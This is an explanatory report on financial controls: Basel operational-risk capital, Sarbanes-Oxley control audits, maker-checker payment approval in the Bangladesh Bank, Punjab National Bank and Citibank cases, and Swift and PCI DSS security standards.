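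British banks will use the Basel II methods until January 2027, when they switch to the new formula with the multiplier set at 1, as ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules* reports. The British regulator argued that one rare loss is a poor guide to the next, and that a loss from nine years ago may come from a business the bank has since left. It prefers to address large past losses through Pillar 2, under which supervisors assess each bank and can require more capital.

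The United States has not yet switched. Its largest banks still calculate their capital twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. In principle, an American bank can therefore still lower its modelled charge by improving its controls, but this helps only if the models give the stricter result. In March 2026 the federal agencies proposed abolishing these models and giving the largest banks a standardised charge for operational risk. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* explains that banks with less than $700 billion in assets would generally be exempt. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the proposal set no date for the change. It was still a proposal in late July,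 when the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) appeared.

### For and against a crude charge

A crude charge has advantages. Anyone with the bank's accounts can check it, the bank can't lower it by using more optimistic models, and the staff who maintained the models can do more useful work. Nobody has to estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year loss from a few years of data. If the purpose of capital is to absorb losses, and supervisors can deal with weak controls directly, perhaps the charge needn't depend on how good those controls are. Sands and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power rely more on standards and inspection than on capital.

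They doubt that the capital absorbs losses very well, though. Suppose a bank has $10 of equity and $100 of risk-weighted assets, and wants to keep its ratio at 10%. If fraud costs it $1, the remaining $9 supports only $90 of assets. Unless the bank has spare equity or enough profit to cover the loss, it must shrink by $10, probably by lending less. It can't use the equity it holds against operational risk without missing its own target.

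Others object that the simple method doesn't measure risk. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the version proposed that March and found that it did not respond properly when a bank's risks changed. They also found that its results generally seemed to vary more across banks than those of the advanced approach, although the reform was meant to make banks comparable. The Committee revised the formula before adopting it, so these findings may not all apply to the final version. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, welcomed lower capital for banks with few losses but complained that a multiplier of 1 would turn the charge into a tax that grows with the bank.

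Sands and colleagues want supervisors to set part of the capital by judgement, raising it for a bank with poor controls and lowering it once the bank fixes them. This would tie the charge to controls far more directly than a ten-year average does. But it would depend on supervisors spotting the problem and making a large bank fix it, which the Federal Reserve had not managed at Daiwa.

### Whether the charge changed banks' controls

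The capital charge itself probably did little to spread separation of duties. Allfirst already had a separate back office in 2002, two years before the Committee agreed the charge. Afterwards, many banks calculated the charge using methods that could not reduce it in return for separating duties, and banks with their own models apparently paid little attention to the results when managing their risks. The charge also gave nobody inside a bank the authority to stop a trader. Shareholders bore the cost, and a manager who wanted to keep a convenient arrangement could do so.

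The conditions attached to the charge are a more plausible influence than the charge itself, because a bank had to change how it worked to meet them and could not just raise capital. To use the advanced approach, a bank needed an independent operational risk department, records of its losses, regular reports to the board and regular audits of the whole system. Internationally active banks had to meet much the same conditions to use the standardised approach. A supervisor could refuse permission to a bank that fell short. These conditions created jobs for people to look for weak controls, and sent their findings above the level of the managers who had ignored the auditors at Barings. Some banks would have hired such people anyway after 1995, so it is hard to say how much of this the rules caused.

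## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the external auditor

Under the Basel capital charge, a bank could keep weak controls as long as its shareholders provided the capital. American securities law instead requires larger listed companies to have an outside auditor test their controls over the accounts every year, including separation of duties, and to publish the result. The requirement, which Congress took 25 years to adopt, covers supermarkets and drug makers as well as banks.

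### From bribery to Enron

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, after Watergate-related investigations found that hundreds of American companies had made illegal or questionable payments, including bribes to foreign officials. Companies had often hidden the money in secret funds or under false descriptions in their books. So besides banning such bribes, the act required companies with publicly traded securities to keep accurate records and to have internal controls that gave reasonable assurance that staff carried out transactions as management had authorised. The accounting firm Rehmann's guide *Understanding Internal Control Audits and Their Impact on Smaller Public Companies* names the act as one of the laws behind today's control reports.

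The 1977 act did not require anyone outside the company to check its controls. Its standard for those controls was also what management had authorised, which is a poor test for detecting bribes that management itself approved.

Banks were the first to need an outside check on their controls. After a wave of bank and savings-and-loan failures in the 1980s drained the funds that insured deposits, Congress passed the FDIC Improvement Act of 1991. The act required managers of larger banks to report on their controls every year, and an independent accountant had to examine the report and give an opinion on it.

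The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applied much the same idea to listed companies in general. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, traces the law to financial reporting failures at companies including Enron and WorldCom, which harmed thousands of shareholders and employees. At WorldCom, a telephone company, senior finance executives had told accountants to record ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated profits.

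Sections 302 and 404 of the act matter most here. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They must confirm that they have evaluated the controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Under Section 404(a), management assesses the company's controls over financial reporting and publishes its conclusion every year. Under Section 404(b), the outside auditor must attest to that assessment. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for these audits and inspects the firms that carry them out.

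### How an audit leads to separate duties

Section 404 leaves companies to decide details such as who may approve an invoice, and they do so because an auditor has to test something specific. Under the current standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), auditors begin with the accounts where a large error is possible and ask "what could go wrong?" The auditor then picks a transaction, such as one purchase, and follows it from the first order to the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff. The auditor also questions the people who handle it and notes each point where someone could enter a false figure or take money, and what is meant to prevent it.

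The auditor tests both the design and the operation of each important control. The design test checks whether the control would work if competent people operated it as intended, and the operation test checks whether they do. The PCAOB ranks the ways of gathering evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking is never enough by itself. Most of Société Générale's checks on Jérôme Kerviel would have failed this standard.

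Suppose a clerk at a manufacturer can both create a supplier in the accounting software and approve its invoices. She adds a supplier called Northfield Packaging, with her own bank account number, and approves an $18,000 invoice for cardboard boxes that never existed. The software pays it in Friday's batch. The ledger shows $18,000 spent on packaging and $18,000 less in the bank, so the books balance. The bank statement matches the ledger, so the employee who reconciles them finds nothing wrong.

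If one employee creates suppliers and another approves invoices, a clerk who sets up a fake supplier needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to get its invoices paid. Many companies also match each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery note, so the clerk would have to forge those too.

Software makes these conflicts fairly easy to find. The company lists the pairs of permissions that no one person should hold and checks every user's permissions against the list. The auditor tests that work and usually also asks who can change permissions, because an administrator could give himself a conflicting pair and remove it before the next check. The PCAOB therefore treats an automated control as lower risk only if the controls over the computer systems are effective.

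A conflict on the list is a deficiency. A North Carolina Department of State Treasurer document gives absent or inadequate separation of duties in a significant account as an example of a deficiency. Whether a deficiency is also a material weakness depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large the error could be, and it can be one even if nobody has stolen anything. A company with even one material weakness cannot report that its controls are effective.

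Suppose an error of $5 million would be material at the manufacturer. The clerk can approve invoices only up to $20,000, and the finance director reviews anything larger. The clerk would need at least 250 false invoices to reach $5 million, and somebody would probably question the purchases. The auditor could reasonably call this a lesser deficiency, which the company does not have to publish. If forty clerks had the same two permissions with no limit, and nobody reviewed new suppliers, it would probably be a material weakness.

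The same arithmetic limits what the audit can do about theft. At $18,000 a week, the clerk would steal $936,000 a year, a serious crime but less than a fifth of the material amount. Section 404 protects the accuracy of the accounts, and a large company's accounts can be accurate even when someone is stealing from it.

The standard is stricter about senior managers. Any fraud by a senior manager, regardless of the amount, is an indicator of a material weakness. Auditors must also look for controls against management override, such as a review of late or unusual ledger entries. Such a review might have caught the false entries at WorldCom.

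Small companies, like small banks, may use compensating controls where they can't separate every duty, if the auditor finds those controls effective. But senior managers at small companies often operate the controls themselves, so the board's audit committee may need to watch those managers more closely.

### What compliance costs

Compliance was expensive in the first years, especially for small companies relative to their revenue. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported an early GAO finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. These fees included the ordinary audit of the accounts, so they overstate the cost of Section 404.

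In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first standard for these audits, adopted in 2004, with AS 2201, which dropped procedures the board considered unnecessary. A 2011 study by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, found a statistically significant drop in compliance costs after the change.

Recent estimates vary because they measure different things. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt many more companies, collects several. In one survey, companies put their first-year cost at $759,000, including consultants and their own staff's time. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017) estimated that the auditor's attestation added 8.8% to audit fees, or about $100,000 a year. The GAO found a median rise in audit fees of $219,000, or 13%, in the year companies lost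 their exemption, after which fees generally levelled off. An increase of $219,000 is about 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $100 million, but 1.1% for a company with sales of $20 million, which could be most of its profit.

The best way to isolate the effect of Section 404 is to compare companies that narrowly had to comply with companies that narrowly did not. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, did this using the SEC's threshold for small companies, which could delay compliance if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. A company at $80 million and one at $70 million should be much alike apart from the rule. Iliev found that Section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously, but also imposed significant costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms.

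The result is about small companies in the early, expensive years, so it is weak evidence about a company worth $5 billion today. The comparison is also reliable only if companies did not choose which side of the threshold they fell on, and some did.

Share prices showed a similar pattern. Zhang (2007), which the SEC also cites, looked at what happened to them when the regulator postponed the deadline. Among small companies, the shares of those given a longer extension rose 1.3% more than the shares of those given a shorter one. The median company in that group was worth $22 million, so the gain came to about $286,000, not far from what a year of compliance might cost. Among companies with a median value of $509 million, the difference was not statistically significant.

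### What investors get for the money

The strongest evidence for involving the external auditor concerns disclosure. The SEC's 2011 study concluded that auditors' tests had generally revealed weaknesses that managers had not disclosed. Managers have a reason to judge their own controls leniently, and many presumably also miss weaknesses.

Investors seem to care about the result. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) followed companies that had reported weak controls and later received a clean opinion from the auditor. Around the time of the clean opinion, the return investors required on the shares fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points after adjusting for the market. For a company with $200 million of equity, that would be worth about $3 million a year, many times the extra audit fee. But a company that repairs its controls may also have replaced its finance chief or sold a troubled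 business, so the better controls may not explain the whole drop. A company whose controls were always sound would not see this gain.

The GAO compared 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt from the auditor's attestation, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 (59%) of the 44 that were not exempt. In a sample this small, a gap of 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The exempt companies are also smaller, and small companies tend to have weaker controls whether or not an auditor tests them.

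A better test came in 2020, when the SEC exempted many companies with annual revenue below $100 million. Most evidence about Section 404 comes from companies that had to start complying, but these companies could stop, and many did. In a 2024 working paper that the SEC cites, McCallen and colleagues found no significant difference afterwards between the newly exempt companies and those still under the rule, either in the weaknesses managers disclosed or in the quality of the accounts.

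The finding on disclosed weaknesses is hard to interpret. Without an auditor, controls might get worse while managers notice fewer of the problems, and the two effects could cancel out. The finding on the quality of the accounts is harder for supporters of the audit to explain. Their best reply is probably that these companies had recently been through control audits and their good habits had not yet faded.

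### Who is exempt

Small companies opposed the auditor's attestation from the start. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, told a House committee that costs would fall and that he opposed another delay for small companies, according to Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox*. The SEC still kept postponing the requirement for them until 2010, when Congress permanently exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2012 Congress added an exemption of up to five years for "emerging growth companies", mostly companies that had recently gone public.

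With the 2020 change, the rules now stand as follows:

| Company | Management assesses controls | Auditor attests |
|---|---|---|
| Float below $75 million | Yes | No |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue below $100 million | Yes | No |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Yes | Yes |
| Float of $700 million or more | Yes | Yes |
| Emerging growth company | Yes | No |

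In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the attestation only from companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two years running and have been reporting to the SEC for five years. Even a large, newly listed company would therefore be exempt at first. The change would exempt 1,596 companies, about 60% of those now covered, and leave roughly 1,100 subject to the requirement. Managers at the exempt companies would still have to assess their own controls, and banks would still have to meet the FDIC's separate rules on attestation.

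The companies above the new line hold 93.5% of the total float, so most of investors' money would still be in companies whose auditors test the controls. The SEC also argues that the newly exempt companies are bigger than those exempt today, have analysts and large shareholders watching them, and tend to have fewer weaknesses in their controls. It concedes that their controls may be better partly because auditors have been testing them.

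Dropping the attestation would save the 1,596 companies about $350 million a year, based on the GAO's median of $219,000 per company. The SEC estimates that its whole proposal, which also relaxes other disclosure rules, would have a net benefit of about $1.87 billion a year. That estimate counts only $73,920 in costs, so it can't include a serious estimate of the errors and frauds that auditors would have caught.

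The proposal has divided opinion. At a House hearing in June 2025, Ann Wagner, who chairs the subcommittee on capital markets, complained that companies had to avoid "a duplicative audit", according to PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets*. In written testimony, Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) said that financial regulation also has indirect costs that may not depend on a company's size, which is a problem for any exemption based on size alone. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. He objected that lighter rules, which Congress meant as temporary help for new companies, would become the permanent default for about 81% of the companies in the SEC's analysis. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives early 2027 as the expected date for final rules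 on the main disclosure reforms.

### What companies do when they may choose

An exempt company can still hire its auditor to attest to its controls, but few do. The SEC reports that at most about 7% of exempt companies did so in any year from 2005 to 2011, and fewer than 6% in 2024.

The simplest explanation is that the audit isn't worth the money to most small companies, and the studies of share prices support this. The SEC adds that managers may ignore benefits that go to others, such as greater confidence in the stock market as a whole. Managers may also refuse the audit because it limits what they can do. Shareholders pay for it, but executives usually decide whether to ask for it.

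Some companies went further and stayed small to avoid the rule. In the first years, an unusual number had a float just under $75 million. They kept it there by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders, or reducing the number of shares in outsiders' hands. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) discusses another method, borrowing money instead of issuing new shares that would add to the float.

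The SEC cites one estimate that this crowding below $75 million was common from 2003 to 2009 and almost absent from 2010 to 2015, although another study, covering 1992 to 2018, found crowding at three different thresholds. If the first estimate is right, companies largely stopped staying below the line once the exemption became permanent in 2010, which should have made staying there more attractive. They may have stopped because the audit had become cheaper, so avoiding it was no longer worth limiting their growth, though few would buy it voluntarily.

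## Maker-checker approval of payments at Bangladesh Bank, Punjab National Bank and Citibank

Maker-checker approval of payments is much cheaper than an outside audit of controls, because most payment software already includes it. Yet Bangladesh Bank, Punjab National Bank and Citibank all lost control of very large sums through systems that were supposed to require more than one person to make a payment.

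### Roles, limits and approvals

An administrator assigns each user a role. Makers enter payments and checkers approve them. Many banks let the same employee do both jobs, but never for the same payment. The software stores the maker's user ID with each entry and rejects an approval from that ID. If a checker corrects the amount, a well-designed system treats the corrected payment as a new entry that someone else must approve. Otherwise a checker could wait for a genuine £80 payment, change it to £80,000 and release it.

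Larger payments usually need more senior approval. A company might set these limits, which are invented:

| Payment | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Up to £10,000 | One checker |
| More than £10,000, up to £250,000 | One manager |
| More than £250,000 | Two managers |

A maker could avoid the manager's approval for an £80,000 payment by splitting it into eight payments of £10,000, so the company would also need to limit each user's daily total.

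Some companies add a release step after approval. The Association of Corporate Treasurers describes a back office in which a manager approves the payment and an administrator releases it, but only to a bank account fixed in advance. The association considers catching mistakes more important than catching fraud in most organisations, because somebody will eventually make a mistake.

### Why business customers decline it

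Banks offer the same control to companies that pay their bills online. According to Kayhan's *Why Dual Approval Matters* (2024), Citi's business customers have to turn it on themselves, but it costs nothing extra, and they can choose which payments need a checker and name a pool of people who can approve them. Citi recommends at least three approvers, so that payments don't stop when one is on holiday. Kayhan responds to customers who trust their staff completely or think they have too few people, and concedes that the idea is still "foreign to many businesses", but gives no figure for how many go without it.

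Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers until their purchases closed, considered dual control but refused it. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered to require a second employee to log in and approve each payment. Choice signed a waiver and also refused a daily limit on transfers. In November 2009, a manager at Choice sent the bank a warning about online fraud and asked whether it could block transfers abroad. The bank said it couldn't and again recommended dual control. The manager replied that a colleague was often alone in the office, so this would be "really tough unless we all shared pass words". In March 2010, a thief used an employee's stolen login to send $440,000 to Cyprus.

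Choice sued the bank and lost. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, Judge Wollman (2014) found the company's excuse weak because the colleague who was often alone had no authority to send payments. The two employees who did have it worked full time, so one could have entered a payment in the morning and the other could have approved it in the afternoon.

Under the American law that governs these transfers, the bank normally bears the loss from a fraudulent order. It can pass the loss to the customer if it offered a commercially reasonable security procedure, the customer refused it in writing, and the bank followed the agreed alternative in good faith. BancorpSouth had a good reason to offer dual control and keep a record of the refusal, but much less reason to insist on dual control, because the waiver protected the bank's money about as well.

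Making the control the default would probably help companies that have never considered it. It might not have helped Choice, which signed the form required to go without it. A bank could refuse to send large payments approved by only one employee, but some customers would then move to a less strict bank.

### Stolen logins at Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, had an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent it payment instructions over Swift, a messaging network for banks. On 4 February 2016, thieves used Swift to send the New York Fed 35 instructions to pay out $951 million. They had compromised the logins of two Bangladesh Bank officials, according to TBS Graduates' *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, points out that Swift's own platform was not breached. The New York Fed said the instructions were "fully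 authenticated", Fortune (2016) reported.

That was true, but authentication identifies a login, not the person using it. In the Choice case, Wollman reasoned that two employees at one company were unlikely to fall for the same scam, because only one in a few thousand people who receive a malicious email clicks on it. If each of two employees has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing a login this way, and the two events are independent, the chance that a thief gets both logins is 1 in 4 million.

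But a thief who gets into one computer may be able to reach the other from there. The chance that at least one of the two employees clicks is about 1 in 1,000. If the thief then reaches the second login half the time, the chance of getting both is about 1 in 2,000, which is 2,000 times higher than if each login had to be stolen independently. Dual control would still have stopped a thief who had only one login, so it might well have saved Choice its $440,000. It protects much less against someone who can spend weeks inside a bank's network.

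The New York Fed also checked payments, but mainly for money laundering and for people under American sanctions, according to Fortune. Fed staff asked Bangladesh Bank on 4 February what the payments were for, and asked again the next day, when the weekend had begun in Dhaka. Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress, wanted to know why the Fed had asked the bank to reconfirm all 35 orders but paid the first five without waiting for an answer, as Inquirer's *New York Fed questioned after hack on Bangladesh account* reported.

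Those five payments came to $101 million. The other 30, worth about $850 million, did not go through. A bank in Sri Lanka returned $20 million, but $81 million reached accounts at RCBC, a bank in the Philippines, and most of that disappeared through casinos in Manila. The Daily Observer, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reports that $15 million has been recovered from the Philippines and $66.4 million is still missing. The Financial Express reported that a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025, but that the police could not say when Bangladesh would get the money.

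After the theft, Bangladesh Bank asked the New York Fed to confirm every instruction by telephone with one of two or three officials whose voices it had on record. A stolen password would not get a thief past that call. But according to Fortune, two sources said the New York Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine payments.

### Messages outside the ledger at Punjab National Bank

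In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, a large Indian bank owned mostly by the state, disclosed about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions at a single branch in Mumbai. The fraud did not require a break-in. Investigators accused a deputy manager and a junior colleague of sending unauthorised guarantees over Swift for the benefit of two jewellers' companies.

In these guarantees, called letters of undertaking, Punjab National Bank promised to repay a short-term loan that another bank, usually an Indian bank's overseas branch, made to an importer. The importer should have had an approved credit limit or put down cash, and the issuing branch should have recorded the guarantee in Punjab National Bank's ledger. But Punjab National Bank had not linked its Swift system to its ledger, so staff could send a guarantee without recording it.

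The lending bank saw a genuine message from Punjab National Bank, but Punjab National Bank's own ledger had no entry for a reviewer to find. The companies repaid old loans as they fell due by borrowing against new guarantees, so for years no default exposed the scheme. It was exposed in January 2018, after the deputy manager had retired. The companies asked for more guarantees, and his successors wanted a cash deposit. The companies objected that they had never needed one before, and the staff could find no record of the earlier guarantees.

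Ross Anderson's advice to require two signatures on a guarantee is little use if both signatories are part of the fraud. If someone outside the branch had compared outgoing Swift messages with the ledger every day, they would have found the first unrecorded guarantee within a day. Punjab National Bank agreed to repay the other banks. The Indian authorities have seized assets and returned a small part of the money.

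### Honest mistakes at Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Its software could make this payment only if staff entered the whole loan as repaid and diverted the principal to an internal account. Staff had to fill in three fields on the screen to divert the principal, but they filled in only one.

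A maker and a checker at a contractor in India approved the payment, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that filling in one field was enough to keep the loan principal inside the bank. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but didn't show the amount. The next day, staff discovered that Citibank had used its own money to pay off the entire $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023.

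All three looked at the payment, but they shared a misunderstanding. Some banks catch typing errors by making the checker retype the details without seeing the maker's entry. Here, that would probably have produced the same wrong instruction three times. Comparing the total leaving the bank with the interest due would have caught the error, because the total was more than 100 times too large.

Some lenders returned about $385 million, but a group of investment managers kept more than $500 million, according to a note by the law firm Choate (2022). A New York judge ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it. Under state law, a creditor who receives money that a borrower owes can sometimes keep it if he had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the judge thought a mistake this large was hard to imagine. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. In December, Reuters (2022)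 reported that about three quarters of the mistaken payments had come back. The ten remaining creditors had agreed to return the rest, according to Bloomberg (2022). Citibank thus lost fairly little for a mistake of this size, but only after more than two years in court. Lenders and their agents have since added clauses to many loan contracts that require the return of mistaken payments.

In April 2024 an employee at Citigroup, Citibank's parent, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction before processing, also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and Citi reversed it several hours later (Estrada, 2025, *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*). NBC Philadelphia reported that Citi told regulators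 about the incident as a "near miss".

Citi said that a payment of that size could never have left the bank, which is surely right. A mistaken credit of $81 million might have been more dangerous, because it would have looked more plausible. Citi had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year, according to the Financial Times. The third employee caught the error by looking at the balances, whereas the checker had looked at the same transaction as the maker. Experiments on double-checking also suggest that people pay less attention when they know someone else is checking.

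### What Swift and the Reserve Bank of India could compel

After the Punjab National Bank fraud, the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises the country's banks, said it had warned banks at least three times since August 2016 about possible misuse of Swift. It then ordered them to link Swift to their ledgers by the end of April 2018. In March 2018 it also banned letters of undertaking for trade credit, even legitimate ones. Its orders on Swift, unlike the earlier warnings, had deadlines, and in early 2019 it fined 36 banks a total of ₹710 million, about $10 million, for missing them. The average fine was less than $300,000, which is trivial for a large bank.

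Swift was slower to accept responsibility for its users' security. In a May 2016 statement quoted by the financial technology company Plaid, it said that Bangladesh Bank, like any other user, was responsible for its own systems. Later that year it launched the Customer Security Programme, which requires users to adopt certain controls and attest every year that they have done so. For 2026 the programme has 26 mandatory controls and six advisory ones, according to Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment*. The mandatory controls include separation of duties for the staff who operate Swift, and a login that needs more than a password.

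An independent assessor must support each attestation, but Swift's *Customer Security Programme* allows that assessor to come from the bank's own risk, compliance or internal audit staff. Swift calls this an assessment, not a full audit, which makes it cheaper than the outside audit that Sarbanes-Oxley requires and probably less reliable. Swift does order some users to hire an outside assessor, choosing some at random and others because they seem risky.

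Deloitte, which sells these assessments, carried out more than 200 in 2025. It found that 80% of large institutions failed at first, and 10% still failed after making fixes. Its clients aren't a random sample and it has an interest in alarming them, but the drop suggests that outside assessors get banks to fix problems.

Swift's main advantage over a regulator is reach. The Reserve Bank of India can give orders only to banks in India, whereas Swift connects more than 11,500 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. Bangladesh Bank supervises its country's banks, so no ordinary banking regulator oversees it. Swift can impose the same conditions on a central bank as on any other user. New users must attest before they can connect, according to the software company Finastra. Card networks have similar leverage over shops that want to take cards.

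Swift can also use its members' caution about each other. A bank can see whether another user has published an attestation and ask for the details, and it may hesitate to do business with a user that refuses. Supervisors usually keep their findings about a bank's controls confidential, so other banks can't act on them.

Cutting off a bank would be a drastic punishment because its customers could lose most of their access to foreign payments. Swift therefore still relies on regulators, and reserves the right to report to them users that fail to attest or comply. It also has less control over what a bank does beyond its connection to the network. The 2026 rules extend mandatory security controls to data passing between Swift systems and the back office, but a rule that protects this data doesn't require a ledger entry for every guarantee. The Reserve Bank of India could order banks to link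 the two systems, and could ban the guarantees.

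## Card networks and cyber insurers as private enforcers

Banks accept Swift's security rules because they need its network, and shops, hotels and websites accept the card networks' rules for the same reason. Visa and Mastercard have made their security standard close to compulsory for anyone who takes cards, although they are not regulators. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and similar attacks, have less power over companies because a company can go without insurance.

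### How the networks agreed on one standard

When a guest pays a hotel by card, the hotel's bank (the acquirer) collects the money from the guest's bank (the issuer) over a network such as Visa. If thieves later steal the hotel's card records, the issuer has to replace the cards and usually refunds its customers for fraudulent purchases. The hotel may lose much less, so, left to itself, it would probably spend too little to protect the records.

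Visa was the first big network to set security rules for merchants. Worldpay, a payments company, reports that Visa announced its programme in 1999 and put it into effect in 2001, though Verizon's *The history of PCI compliance* dates its introduction to 2000. The other networks followed with their own. TaoSecurity's 2005 blog post *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines* lists programmes from Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover. A hotel that took all four cards had to deal with all four programmes. Many merchants struggled to comply, according to Worldpay, while well-known breaches and losses from online fraud added to the pressure for a joint response.

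In December 2004 Visa and Mastercard combined their requirements in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. John Shaughnessy, a Visa executive, explained in Hospitality Technology's *Credit Report* that a merchant could now pass one check and all the main networks would accept the result. Two years later the networks set up a council to maintain the standard, but each network still enforces it separately.

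### Contracts, fines and exemptions

A hotel's contract is with its acquirer, which is a bank, so Visa enforces the standard through acquirers. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* explains that acquirers are responsible for their merchants' compliance. If a merchant doesn't comply, Visa can charge the acquirer a penalty, which it calls an assessment. The acquirer has to pay, and is not allowed to tell the merchant that Visa imposed the penalty on the merchant. But the acquirer's contract can require the merchant to reimburse it.

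Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, reported that Visa's rules set penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $200,000 for three or more. A large retailer could pay that easily, but a restaurant might struggle to. The acquirer can also end the contract, and a merchant that no acquirer will accept can't take cards. A shop with sales of $2 million a year, 80% of them by card, would risk losing about $31,000 in sales for each week it couldn't take cards.

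Small merchants mostly check themselves. Under Mastercard's rules, merchants in the two lowest of its four tiers fill in a yearly questionnaire about their own security. Mastercard planned to make second-tier merchants pay an outside assessor by the end of 2010, but it postponed the deadline by six months and made the outside assessment optional, according to American Banker's *MasterCard revises level 2 merchant PCI measure*. Visa excuses eligible merchants from proving compliance if at least 75% of their transactions come through chip-card terminals or certain other secure technologies, though they must still comply.

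These concessions make commercial sense. The networks earn money when people use cards, so they lose revenue if the rules drive a merchant away.

### What the standard requires on access

The current version is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). Suppose a hotel chain keeps card numbers in a database, and Priya, a developer, has changed the booking software. She works in a test system, which the chain must separate from the live one with access controls. The chain must also separate the roles of people working in the two systems, so that only reviewed and approved changes reach the live one. A small company can let one person fill both roles if extra procedures keep that person accountable. For example, a developer might have administrator rights in the test system but only an ordinary user account in the live one.

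Tom, who administers the database, gets only the rights his job requires, a principle known as least privilege. An authorised manager has to approve those rights and document the approval. Tom has his own account, so the log shows what he did, and the chain must close the account as soon as he leaves. Staff may share an account only in exceptional cases, such as an emergency, and only if management approves and the chain can still trace every action to one person.

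Since 31 March 2025, nearly everyone who enters the card systems over a network has needed multi-factor authentication. This requires two different kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a smart card, so two passwords don't count. The earlier rule covered only administrators and people connecting from outside. The standard suggests, but does not require, privileged-access management, which lends out administrators' rights only when they are needed.

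Multi-factor authentication involves only one person, although it sounds a little like dual control. It stops a thief who has stolen an employee's password, but it doesn't stop the employee from misusing their own access.

### Split knowledge

The standard does require dual control for one narrow task, handling encryption keys by hand. The hotel chain encrypts its stored card numbers, but anyone with both the database and the key can read them all. Staff occasionally have to load a key into a device by hand, for example when they replace an old one. The standard then requires two people to take part. It also requires split knowledge, which means that each person knows only one component of the key and that component reveals nothing about the rest.

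Suppose the key is 7391, although a real one would be far longer. Giving two people half each isn't secure enough, because if Tom knew the 73 and his colleague Aisha knew the 91, Tom would have to try at most 100 keys instead of 10,000.

Instead, a secure device gives Tom a random number, 2864. It then calculates a number for Aisha so that the two add up to the key, one digit at a time and ignoring anything carried:

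| | First digit | Second digit | Third digit | Fourth digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Aisha | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Key | 7 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

In the second column, for instance, 8 + 5 = 13, which leaves 3. Tom learns nothing about the key from 2864, because each of the 10,000 possible keys would match exactly one number that Aisha might hold. To load the key, they each type in their own number, and the device adds the two numbers without showing either of them the result.

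If Aisha loses her number, nobody can rebuild the key from Tom's alone. Some companies therefore use three components, any two of which are enough to rebuild the key. But when people change jobs, one person could end up knowing two components. If Tom once held component A, he should never receive B or C, even after he has handed A to someone else, because he may remember A or have kept a copy.

### How many companies comply

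Verizon, the American telecoms company, also sells security assessments. Its *2024 Payment Security Report* measures how many companies meet the whole standard at an interim check, several months before their annual assessment. The share was 48% in 2015, peaked at 55% in 2016, fell to 28% in 2019, rose to 43% in 2020 and dropped to 14% in 2023. Nearly all of these companies had passed an earlier assessment.

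The fall to 14% is less alarming than it looks, because companies in 2023 were missing only 4.5% of the controls on average, compared with 7.7% in 2019. A company can easily be close to full compliance without reaching it. Even if the standard had only 40 controls, far fewer than it has, and each was in place 95.5% of the time independently of the others, a company would have all 40 only 16% of the time.

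The samples are also small. Verizon's percentages are consistent with about 63 companies in 2023, nine of them fully compliant, and about 34 in 2022. Verizon also blames the extra work of moving to a new version of the standard. The figures are therefore poor evidence of a trend among the world's merchants, but better evidence that companies let controls lapse between assessments.

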